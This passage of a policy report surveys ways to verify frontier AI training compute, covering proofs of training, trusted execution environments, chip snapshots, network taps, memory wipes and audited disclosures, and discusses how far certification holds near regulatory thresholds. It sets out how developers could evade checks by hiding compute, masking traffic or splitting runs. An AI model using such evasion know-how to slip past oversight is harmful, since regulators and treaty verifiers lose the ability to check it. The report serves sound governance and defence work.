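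Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, report a far smaller overhead on newer hardware. When they trained models of about 40 billion parameters on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, the overhead was 10–13%, all of it due to encrypted communication between the chips. They tested a single server and didn't measure traffic between servers, which a frontier run can't avoid. They also assumed the chips were secure.

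That security is the main weakness. According to Srivastava and colleagues, users lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that these environments typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that a government with full control of a data centre could probably defeat them if inspectors relied on them alone. It also describes current versions as generally impractical for large-scale frontier training.

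### Cost, secrecy and trust

The table applies the published overheads to a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million under the earlier assumptions about chips and prices. The overheads come from much smaller runs, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Method | Extra cost | Outsiders who see the weights | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | $180,000, plus replays | The verifier | Statistical tests with known gaps |
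| Srivastava and colleagues' replay | $3–6 million, plus $18–24 million for an audit | The auditor | At least one auditor |
| Verde with two companies | $33 million | The other company | At least one of the companies |
| Training Witnesses | Up to $2.7 million | The verifier | The obfuscated attestor |
| Trusted execution environment | $1.4–1.8 million | Nobody | The chip maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | $14 billion | Nobody | The cryptography and the circuit |

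The cheaper methods are easiest to justify for enforcing domestic law, because a regulator can order a company to open its records and punish it for lying. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will cheat only if it is very likely to get away with it. If so, a 63% chance of catching widespread cheating, which Training Witnesses might provide when 100 steps are invalid, could be a strong deterrent when combined with a fine of 3% of global turnover. Showing weights to an auditor is also a smaller change where the law gives auditors access to confidential material, as Illinois's will.

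Rival governments have more reason to want zero-knowledge proofs. Neither side is likely to hand over the weights of its best models, and China has little reason to accept a report signed with keys from an American chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* points out that anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof without trusting a chip vendor. The same proof could convince both governments and any third country. A treaty may also need more certainty than a domestic law, because a fine does little good if the banned model turns out to be dangerous.

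A developer could start with replay and move to proofs later. Much of the work on one would carry over to the other, because both need deterministic training and a committed record of the run. The obfuscated attestor in Training Witnesses would be a natural part to replace first, since the system's security proof already assumes something stronger than that attestor.

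## How can a verifier know that no compute was left out?

A verifier needs evidence about the developer's chips as well as a proof of the declared run, because the proof covers only what the developer declares. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the company declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and proves every step, it has accounted for about 3% of that capacity. The company may have left the rest idle, used it to serve customers, or used it to train a much larger model.

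The missing evidence has to cover both the data centres the verifier knows about and any it doesn't. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify today or in the near future, partly because only a few companies own enough chips to matter. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called the research "nascent" in 2025, and most of the technical tools are still designs or early prototypes.

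### Snapshots saved by the chips

One approach is to have the chips keep a record that inspectors can read later. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with three parts:

1. **On the chip:** Firmware (low-level built-in software) occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. Security features in the hardware attest that the chip is running the approved firmware.
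2. **In the data centre:** For every model, the developer keeps a training transcript with the data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. **In the supply chain:** Countries that produce chips track each one, so that an owner can't under-report how many it has.

Inspectors pick a random sample of chips. For each snapshot from these chips, the developer supplies the hash of a matching transcript, and the two sides securely check that retraining from this transcript would have produced the snapshot. A snapshot that cannot be reproduced from any transcript is evidence of undeclared training.

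The sample can be small. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over 90 days would occupy about 3,200 H100s. If the company owns 100,000, a random sample of 100 chips would include at least one of the 3,200 about 96% of the time. That chip must also have saved a snapshot during the run, so the firmware has to save snapshots at intervals shorter than the shortest run the verifier wants to detect.

Snapshots would work well with a proof of training, because a developer that had committed to its weights at every step could show that a snapshot matched one of those commitments instead of retraining.

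The system covers only chips that have the firmware and that governments can find. Shavit acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Those chips, along with consumer graphics cards, set a minimum size for the runs that the system can detect. Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones get faster.

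### Six layers of evidence

In 2025, Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to expand this approach into six largely independent layers. The layers are meant to detect the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | What it observes | Compute it can cover | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record of its activity | Chips with secure versions of these features | Some features are common, but secure versions need new designs |
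| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Chips behind a tapped link | Needs suitable taps and analysis methods |
| Analog sensors | Physical signals such as power use | Data centres with sensors | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better models of AI workloads |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff report | Any site whose staff come forward | Ready |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Any site whose staff inspectors can question | Largely ready |
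| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Any site, including hidden ones | In use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully, and that using several would guard against the failure of any one. They expect chip features to leave the smallest margin of error in the long run. Until research advances, they think a determined state could probably get around all three technical layers. The other three layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

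The analog layer has some experimental results. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* estimated training FLOP from a GPU's power draw, its use of memory bandwidth and its traffic with other GPUs. The median error was 10.4% on workloads that were new to the system. Under deliberate attempts to fool it, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a run of 10^25 FLOP would look like one of 5.9 × 10^24. Sensors like these could reveal that a supposedly idle cluster is in use, but they are too imprecise to settle which side of a threshold a run is on.

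AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting inspectors inside AI companies, as governments do with nuclear plants and banks, rather than waiting for better technology. Inspectors could question employees and examine the infrastructure by hand, which the article argues would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a run that occupies thousands of chips and dozens of staff for weeks. But inspectors can't count operations by looking at a server, so they would still need the developer's records to work out a run's size.

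### Network taps and random samples

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a June 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It describes a system that rival governments could install in existing data centres within weeks or months. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

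The design divides the data centre into sealed units. For inference, a unit could be as small as a few hundred chips. Verification then works like this:

1. A tap hashes everything that enters or leaves a unit. It sends the hashes along an optical fibre that both sides can read, so the developer can check that nothing else is leaking out.
2. The developer stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and records what each stretch of hashes represents.
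3. The verifier later picks random hashes to check.
4. The developer feeds the matching data into a small group of computers in its own building, with no connection to any outside network except a tightly controlled link.
5. At least three separate systems repeat the computation. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the third.
6. A result leaves the building only if the systems agree.

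The duplication is there because neither government would trust a chip the other supplied. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

If 3,000 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. This holds whether there are a million records or a trillion, so the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the data centre. But the guarantee applies only to work that left a record. Chips could do other work inside a unit and send nothing through the tap, or send the results out by another route. The design therefore adds guards, optional checks on the chips' memory, and shielding and jamming against hidden signals.

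Cankaya would replace the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs "if and when they mature". The verifier's equipment would then never handle the developer's data. At the speed of zkLLM, the 2024 system that Cankaya cites, 3,000 proofs of a forward pass would take one A100 about a month. FlashProve, which came out about four months after Cankaya's paper, could prove 3,000 full-length requests on one H100 in under eight hours. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. But nobody has worked out how to reproduce a chip's exact rounding efficiently inside such a proof. The design needs this to match the recorded traffic exactly.

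Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring inference, because the chips exchange far more data. Either the sealed unit must be large enough to contain the whole run, or the taps must keep up with the much faster links inside it. Cankaya suggests sampling the light in those links at random, but engineers are still testing whether that is feasible.

Engineers could in principle build most of the system from existing components, but nobody has assembled and tested all of it. The two governments would also need a procedure for telling a fault from cheating. The agreement would soon collapse if every mismatch counted as a violation, but the checks would deter nobody if a government could blame any mismatch on a malfunction.

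### Showing that chips have no room for other work

A verifier can also look for undeclared compute by checking how much memory, computing time and network capacity a chip has left after its declared work.

In a memory challenge, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and times its answers to questions about that data. According to Cankaya, reading from a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can use this timing difference to tell which server holds the data.

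Filling the memory also wipes it, which would destroy any model the developer was secretly training there. The developer then reloads the permitted model and resumes serving customers. Cankaya estimates that filling a unit's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take several hours.

A wipe has to be almost complete to be useful. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, gives the example of a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A one-gigabyte model would take up 0.005% of the rack's memory, so the wipe would have to cover more than 99.99% of it.

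Traffic limits can restrict training without blocking inference, because chips in training constantly exchange gradients, while chips serving customers mostly receive and send text. The essay estimates inference traffic from Google's figures for late 2025, when the company had the equivalent of about three million H100s and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That comes to about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 kilobytes, per second for every 100 chips. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would therefore leave room for text, though not for video. At that speed, sending ten gigabytes of gradients would take 28 hours, compared with a fortieth of a second over the fast links that normally connect racks.

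Even so, the essay concludes that traffic limits alone might barely slow training. In reinforcement learning, most of the compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference and needs little communication. Much of a training run could therefore look like ordinary use by customers.

### Why 95%?

The essay estimates that a proof of work or memory would have to account for more than 95% of the computation on monitored chips. This estimate starts from the share of chips that might go unmonitored. When intelligence agencies estimated how many tanks, warheads and similar weapons other countries were hiding, their median error was within 15%. Compute should be easier to track, but the essay assumes that a government could still hide about 5% of its chips in secret data centres.

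A cheater would then have that 5% regardless of what happened at the monitored sites. If the verifier couldn't account for half the computation at those sites, the cheater would have roughly ten times as much. If the unexplained share were below 5%, the monitored sites would at most double the cheater's compute, so the cheater would have less to gain from using them.

The 95% figure therefore depends on the assumption about hidden data centres. If a country could hide only 1% of its chips, the same argument would require the verifier to account for 99% of the rest. If it could hide 20%, the verifier would gain much less by accounting for 95% rather than 80%. The figure is also an estimate of what it would take to slow frontier training substantially, not to keep every model below a fixed number of FLOP.

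The essay proposes two alternatives to the 95% target, and argues that any one of the three would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

| Measure | Target | Could governments have it ready in a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | Account for more than 95% of computation | Probably, but nobody has demonstrated a robust version |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | Perhaps not |
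| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Leave less than 0.01% of traffic open to hidden data | Probably, but prototypes allow about 1% |

The targets for wipes and recomputation depend on the traffic limit. At 100 kilobytes per second, a three-gigabyte model takes about eight hours to load, so a wipe every few minutes would erase the model long before it finished loading.

When the essay appeared, no prototype had reached any of these targets. In a later edit, its author was more optimistic and wrote that memory proofs and recomputation are probably workable on short notice. The measures might work for about a year before developers found training methods that needed less communication. AI systems that could do the research themselves might find such methods sooner.

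### Proofs of compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper at the leading machine learning conference ICML 2026, also centers on whether new algorithms could get around limits on communication. It defines a property called compartmentalization and argues that inference naturally has this property and frontier training can't. The intuition is probably that separate groups of chips can answer different customers without sharing much, while training one model requires combining the results from all the chips.

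The paper introduces protocols that test whether everything a data centre is doing has this property. The developer could take the test without revealing confidential information and keep serving customers. The paper argues that no data centre could pass while doing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to evade the test.

This claim is stronger than the one in the essay, whose author sees no reason why training must always need more communication than inference. If the paper is right, verifiers would have a test that doesn't become obsolete with every advance in training methods. They also wouldn't need a FLOP count or a description of any run, because the test would detect a pattern that all frontier training shares.

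For the same reason, the test couldn't replace a proof of training compute. It is meant to distinguish frontier training from inference, but a regulator enforcing a law that allows a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and regulates one of 1.1 × 10^25 needs to know the run's size. The test also covers only the data centres where the verifier can apply it.

### Accounts for a whole company

A company could also publish an account of what all its chips did, as it does with its finances. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for companies to do this regularly and for independent auditors to check the results. The auditors would check that the compute they can see went where the company claims, and that there is no compute they can't see.

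Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI needs such disclosures, including plans that don't limit compute directly. For example, a company might agree to test a model before using it internally, but skip the tests when it runs the model on chips that nobody is monitoring.

A week later, Dean and Larsen published a detailed version, built on the GPU-hour logs described earlier. Each entry would record the type of chip, the time, and either the code and datasets or the model and number of tokens, depending on the work. The company would classify the work using both AI and human reviewers, estimate how much time its chips spent idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. The report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had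 classified as not improving capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the labels were fair.

Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging and auditing would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. No company has tested this, and Dean and Larsen write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

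An error of 6% would be tolerable for some purposes. If a company reported cutting capabilities research from its usual 64% of compute to 20%, the auditors could be sure that most of the reduction was real. The error would be a bigger problem for the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen consider, since a company that reported 15% might have used 21% if the error is a share of its total compute. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% of the total over 90 days is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

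Disclosures could still help a verifier who already has a proof of training. The verifier could estimate GPU-hours from the FLOP total in the proof and compare the estimate with the company's log entry for that run. A large discrepancy would be a reason to look further. The log would also show what the company claims its other chips were doing, and the verifier could check those claims against inspections and sensor readings.

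Of the proposals for known data centres, this is one of the easiest to start because it needs no new hardware. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for lying.

### Inference only, or training under a limit?

These mechanisms could support two different agreements. Under inference-only verification, monitored chips may only run approved models, not train them or do any other work. Under training verification, developers may train models within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui reports growing interest in putting inference first, and cites a plan called AI 2040 that would verify inference initially and training later.

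The argument for inference-only verification is that it is easier, because any training at all is a violation and the verifier doesn't need a rule for counting FLOP or a history of the training data. Cankaya points out that checking whether a model is on an approved list is unambiguous. The sealed units can be small, the traffic is light enough to record, and cryptographers can already prove short pieces of inference from a large model. A government that wanted to stop frontier training quickly would have more tools than one that wanted to cap it.

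The ban on training is also the main drawback. It would stop a university from training a small model on a monitored cluster, and a company from fixing a flaw in a model it already sells. It would be useless for enforcing the laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois, all of which allow large training runs and attach duties to them. Lui accepts that training verification is probably harder, but values it because it would let some training continue. Lui warns researchers against putting most of their technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but doesn't want them to abandon it.

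That warning seems right if a pause is supposed to end. Without a way to verify training, governments could extend the ban or lift it and trust each other, but they couldn't move to an agreed limit. Inference-only verification is also harder than it looks, because much of reinforcement learning is inference. The verifier has to confirm which model produced the text and account for nearly all of the chips' time.

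Cankaya objects to relying on FLOP totals for a different reason. They indicate little about whether a model has dangerous abilities or what people use it for, so the MIRI design is meant to identify each computation. If a treaty also set a FLOP limit, a verifier could check it by adding up the operations in these records. This system would be far more intrusive than issuing a single certificate for each model.

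How soon governments want to act may matter more than which approach is better in principle. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres reopen. If they reopened for inference first, as AI 2040 proposes, governments wouldn't need proofs of training compute until the second stage. That could give researchers some of the 36 months that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they need.

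## Why are runs just below the threshold the hardest to certify?

Runs just below a threshold are hard to certify because uncertainty that wouldn't matter for a small run can make it unclear whether they crossed the threshold. The largest uncertainty usually comes from computation that the developer can't account for, and a better proof of the declared run doesn't remove it. If a company has enough chips, its unexplained computation can exceed the threshold, in which case even a small run can't be certified.

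### Small lies take more checks to catch

A developer that declares a run at half the threshold could break the rule only by hiding as much training as it declared. At 99% of the threshold, it would have to hide only about 1% of the amount it declared. Less hidden training leaves fewer traces, so a verifier who relies on random checks has to make more checks to detect it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a formula for a developer that trains on more data than it committed to. If the real dataset is *a* times as large as the declared one, a randomly chosen training input has a 1/*a* chance of coming from the declared part. The chance that Q checks find at least one undeclared example is therefore

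1 − a^(−Q)

The table shows how many checks give a 99% chance of detection. The last two rows apply the formula to new cases. The costs assume $12 per check, the paper's upper estimate for proving a single operation.

| Real data as a multiple of declared data | Declared size of a run that really used 10^26 FLOP | Checks needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2 | $24 |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 7 | $84 |
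| 1.1 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 49 | $588 |
| 1.05 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 95 | $1,140 |
| 1.01 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 463 | $5,556 |

Close to the threshold, halving the margin roughly doubles the number of checks needed. But even 463 checks cost less than 0.01% of a $100 million training budget. Catching an excess of 0.1% would take about 4,600 checks and cost $55,000.

The margin makes no difference for other ways of hiding compute. If the model is wider than declared, its weight matrices have the wrong shape, and opening a single committed weight reveals this whether the model is 1% wider or twice as wide. If the developer runs extra steps, the network tap counts more exchanges between servers than the record has steps, so the verifier only has to compare two whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit aimed only at a compute threshold would cost $15,000–25,000, while an audit for every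 kind of cheating would cost $7–14 million because it would need 500 to 1,000 proofs of whole steps. They caution that a formal analysis could still find cases that the smaller audit misses.

The weight swap described earlier is one such case. The verifier is equally likely to sample the step with the swap whether the secret training was slightly larger than the declared run or a hundred times larger. A run declared far below the threshold is then no easier to certify than one just below it, so sampling alone gives little reason to think near-threshold runs are harder to certify.

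### Estimates that could fall on either side

Measurement error gives stronger support. The European guidelines accept an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports R, the true count could be anywhere from 0.7R to 1.3R. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that gives:

| Reported compute (FLOP) | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| Below 7.7 × 10^24 | The run is under the threshold |
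| 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 | The run could be on either side |
| Above 1.4 × 10^25 | The run is over the threshold |

The same 30% error is harmless for a run reported at 2 × 10^24.

Combining two estimates can still leave it unclear which side of the threshold a run falls on. Suppose the hardware method gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a run and the architecture method gives 1.19 × 10^25. These estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the average difference Erben and colleagues found in their sample. Their geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold, and their harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, just under it. The study recommends both means in different places, and the choice between them decides whether this model is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

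An exact proof would show which side of the threshold a declared run falls on. It counts the run's operations, so it can distinguish 9.99 × 10^24 from 1.001 × 10^25 as easily as 10^24 from 10^25. This precision is the best reason to want a proof for a run near the threshold, because a rough estimate is good enough for most other runs.

A proof of training compute is only as precise as the rule for counting it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the more detailed calculation gives a total about 6% higher than the common formula. With the same gap, a run that totals 9.6 × 10^24 by the formula would exceed 10^25 by the detailed count, and a developer could produce a valid proof of either total. The regulator would have to fix the rule before training begins. Otherwise, a developer near the threshold could pick whichever rule gives the lower total.

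### Compute that nobody can account for

The proof also leaves out anything that the developer doesn't declare. Let D be the size of the declared run, K the total computation that the developer's chips could have performed over the same period, and u the share of K that remains unaccounted for. In the worst case, all of that share went into the same model. The verifier can then be sure that the model is within the threshold T only if

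D + uK ≤ T

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer has a capacity of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about what 100,000 H100s can do in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Suppose also that u is 6%, the error that Dean and Larsen think company-wide compute audits could achieve. The unexplained compute is then 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so only runs declared at 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less qualify. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't qualify, even with a flawless proof of every step.

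If the declared figure is an estimate that could be up to 30% too low, the verifier has to multiply D by 1.3 as well. The next table shows how better evidence would raise the limit for the same developer:

| Evidence about the declared run | Unaccounted share of capacity | Largest declared run that qualifies (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate accurate to 30% | 6% | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Exact proof | 6% | 8.2 × 10^25 |
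| Exact proof | 1% | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| Exact proof | 0.1% | 9.97 × 10^25 |

All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has shown that an audit can reach 6%, let alone 0.1%.

The size of the uncertain band depends on how many chips the developer has. Under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the company in this example couldn't certify any run, because its unexplained compute is nearly twice the threshold. To certify a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for all but 0.33% of its capacity. A company with 5,000 H100s could certify runs of up to about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, because its unexplained 6% would be less than 10^24 FLOP.

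At the other extreme, Google had the equivalent of about three million H100s in late 2025. 6% of the computation that many chips can do in 90 days is about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the American threshold. For a company of this size, even a run far below the threshold is impossible to certify.

A longer period also widens the band. If a secret run could have lasted 18 months, the 100,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. Six percent of that is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so again no run would qualify.

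The formula is deliberately pessimistic. Some of the unexplained share is probably idle time or bad record-keeping, and scattered minutes on thousands of chips are hard to turn into useful training. If the verifier also has evidence that the starting weights were random and that the training data wasn't generated by another model, there are fewer ways hidden compute could have contributed to the declared model.

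The developer could instead use its hidden compute to train a separate model. To rule out a separate model above the threshold, the verifier needs uK to be less than T, regardless of the size of the declared run. A developer that declares 10^24 FLOP could be hiding the same model as one that declares 9.9 × 10^25. Near-threshold runs are harder to certify only when hidden compute could have gone into the declared run.

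### Stopping short and splitting up

A sharp threshold also gives developers a reason to train just below it, where the evidence is weakest. A company that plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP can avoid the duties that begin at 10^26 by using about 5% less compute. This is legal and would probably make little difference to the model. It's hard to tell whether companies do this, because most keep their training totals secret.

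Breaking up a large run to stay under the threshold is a more serious problem. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer into smaller ones to avoid reporting rules. They describe several forms:

- **Sequential jobs:** The developer trains a model partway, then moves the weights to another cloud account or provider and continues there. Each job is below the threshold.
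- **Parallel jobs:** Several accounts train copies of the same model at the same time and periodically share their updates.
- **Masking:** The developer makes training look like something else, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that it resembles a service answering customers.

Sequential splitting is the easiest, because the training itself hardly changes.

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies detect structuring by adding up each customer's jobs. A provider would record a job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its servers, without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider would flag the job as possible training if any of these figures exceeded a set value. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs of 10^24 or more, so that splitting a run into a few dozen pieces wouldn't hide it.

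The system would then add up the compute used by flagged jobs that ran one after another, and by simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. Suppose a customer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into four equal jobs at four providers. Each job uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold, but the sum is above it, so the customer would face an inspection.

The system would also flag customers whose combined jobs ran fast enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Seferis and Fist reason that a model trained more slowly would be out of date when finished. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation, so this rule would probably flag many companies that only run models for customers. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be large enough to trigger them.

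Masking a job with fake activity doesn't defeat the method, since it can only add to the job's measured computation and traffic. Parallel jobs are harder to catch. Researchers have trained models on separate clusters with about 500 times less communication than usual, but only models of up to a billion parameters. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, exchanging 810 gigabytes at each of a million steps would total 810 million gigabytes. Even 500 times less would be 1.6 million gigabytes, which a cloud company would notice. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a frontier model almost independently and combine them at the end.

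The paper supports its case with argument, not an experiment. The method needs providers to check customers' identities and share records with each other or a regulator. A developer that used several shell companies could avoid detection if nobody linked the companies to each other. The method also relies on the cloud company being independent of the developer, which isn't true when a developer owns its data centres.

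A proof of training could catch some kinds of structuring without tracking customers. In a sequential split, the second job begins from partly trained weights. If the regulator requires evidence that the starting weights were random, the developer has to include the first job in the proof. Under the same requirement, a developer that trains parts of a model separately and combines them has to count the compute used for every part. This works for models the developer submits for certification, but not for those it keeps secret.

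Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition also encourages designs that technically comply with the rule but defeat its purpose. A developer near the threshold gains the most from such a design, because a small reduction in the official count is enough to stay below it.

### How much is at stake

A small excess matters little for safety. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP should be about as capable as a similar one trained with 9.9 × 10^25. Even if the developer in the earlier example declared 9.9 × 10^25 and secretly added all its unexplained compute, the total would be only 17% above the threshold. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, less than two months of efficiency gains would have the same effect as 17% more compute.

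The bigger concern is that very capable models can be below the threshold without any cheating. Most of the 2026 Claude models are below 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan disclosed. Some of them advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less compute than the threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Even a perfect proof that a model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be poor evidence that it needs no oversight.

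The disclosure also raises doubts about estimating compute from outside. McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much Anthropic uses. The forum commenter Vladimir_Nesov wrote that an earlier guess for one generation of Claude Opus models was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but that several of those models were probably below 10^26. Erben and colleagues want regulators to investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. An honest developer that trains efficiently could easily trigger such an investigation, and near a threshold it would need better evidence than its model's performance to clear itself.

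backslashN draws a more worrying conclusion for treaties. Some plans assume that governments can safely let AI methods spread as long as they monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller and unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the most capable Claude models probably still needed more than 10^26.

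Forecasts give a rough idea of how many models regulators will have to deal with. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) both extrapolate from a database of notable public models:

| Forecast | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
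| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10–80) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | Not given | 235 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario. Both forecasts rely on outside estimates of training compute, so they may be too high if other companies are as efficient as Anthropic.

Kumar and Manning's central figures imply that about 84 models will be between the two thresholds by the end of 2028. If those models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about seven would fall between 8.2 × 10^25 and 10^26, the uncertain band in the earlier example. That is few enough for a regulator to examine each one, unless developers start aiming for the band.

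### Requiring proof before the other duties begin

One remedy is to require developers to prove the size of their runs starting well below the threshold for the other duties. Suppose those duties begin at 10^26 FLOP, but developers have to prove the size of any run above 10^25 FLOP. A company with a run of 10^26 FLOP could then no longer escape scrutiny by reporting 1% less compute than it used. To avoid both requirements, it would have to claim that the run was a tenth of its real size, a lie that chip counts or electricity use could expose. The lower trigger has borderline cases too, but a company that wrongly reports a run of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP as below it avoids only the proof requirement.

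The Illinois law does the reverse, since it requires an audit only from companies that have already crossed 10^26.

Anthropic called a regulatory threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

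David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 cutoff could burden smaller developers and favor richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the cutoff is about 100 times below the level of leading frontier models. Erben and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

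Separate thresholds for proof and for other duties would partly answer these objections. A regulator could verify the size of many runs but test only a few models in depth. At the 2–10% overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate, proving the size of a $14 million run of 10^25 FLOP would still cost an extra $280,000 to $1.4 million, plus the audit. A minimum revenue like the $500 million in the American laws would exempt small companies.

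### Making developers prove their margin

A law could also treat every run as over the threshold unless the developer shows that D + uK is at most T. Poor records would then count against the developer, giving it a commercial reason to improve them. In the earlier example, reducing the unaccounted share from 6% to 1% would let it train a model with 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 8.2 × 10^25 without taking on the extra duties.

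This rule would be harshest on the largest companies. With a threshold of 10^25, hardly any of them could certify a run, so in practice the duties would apply to all their models. That seems acceptable if the duties are reporting and testing, since these companies have the money to comply. The rule would be much harder to defend if the threshold triggered a ban, because a company could be forbidden to train a small model just because it owned too many chips.

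Graded duties would reduce the incentive to stop just short of the threshold. If the amount of testing increased steadily with compute, a 1% error in measuring compute would change a developer's obligations only slightly. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty partly does this by requiring approval and monitoring for a range of compute below its ban. The ban still needs a fixed limit, and a false certificate would do the most damage at that limit.

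Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They expect a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload stable, but someone would have to know the size of the largest run. A developer couldn't prove in advance that its own run would stay under a limit that depended on a rival's secret total.

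### Testing the model instead

Capability tests could catch powerful models that were trained with little compute. The European Commission's power to classify models below the threshold already allows for such tests. But the tests only work once a model is at least partly trained.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures of this kind but says loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to address. The measure covers only initial training, so it misses what the model learns from later reinforcement learning.

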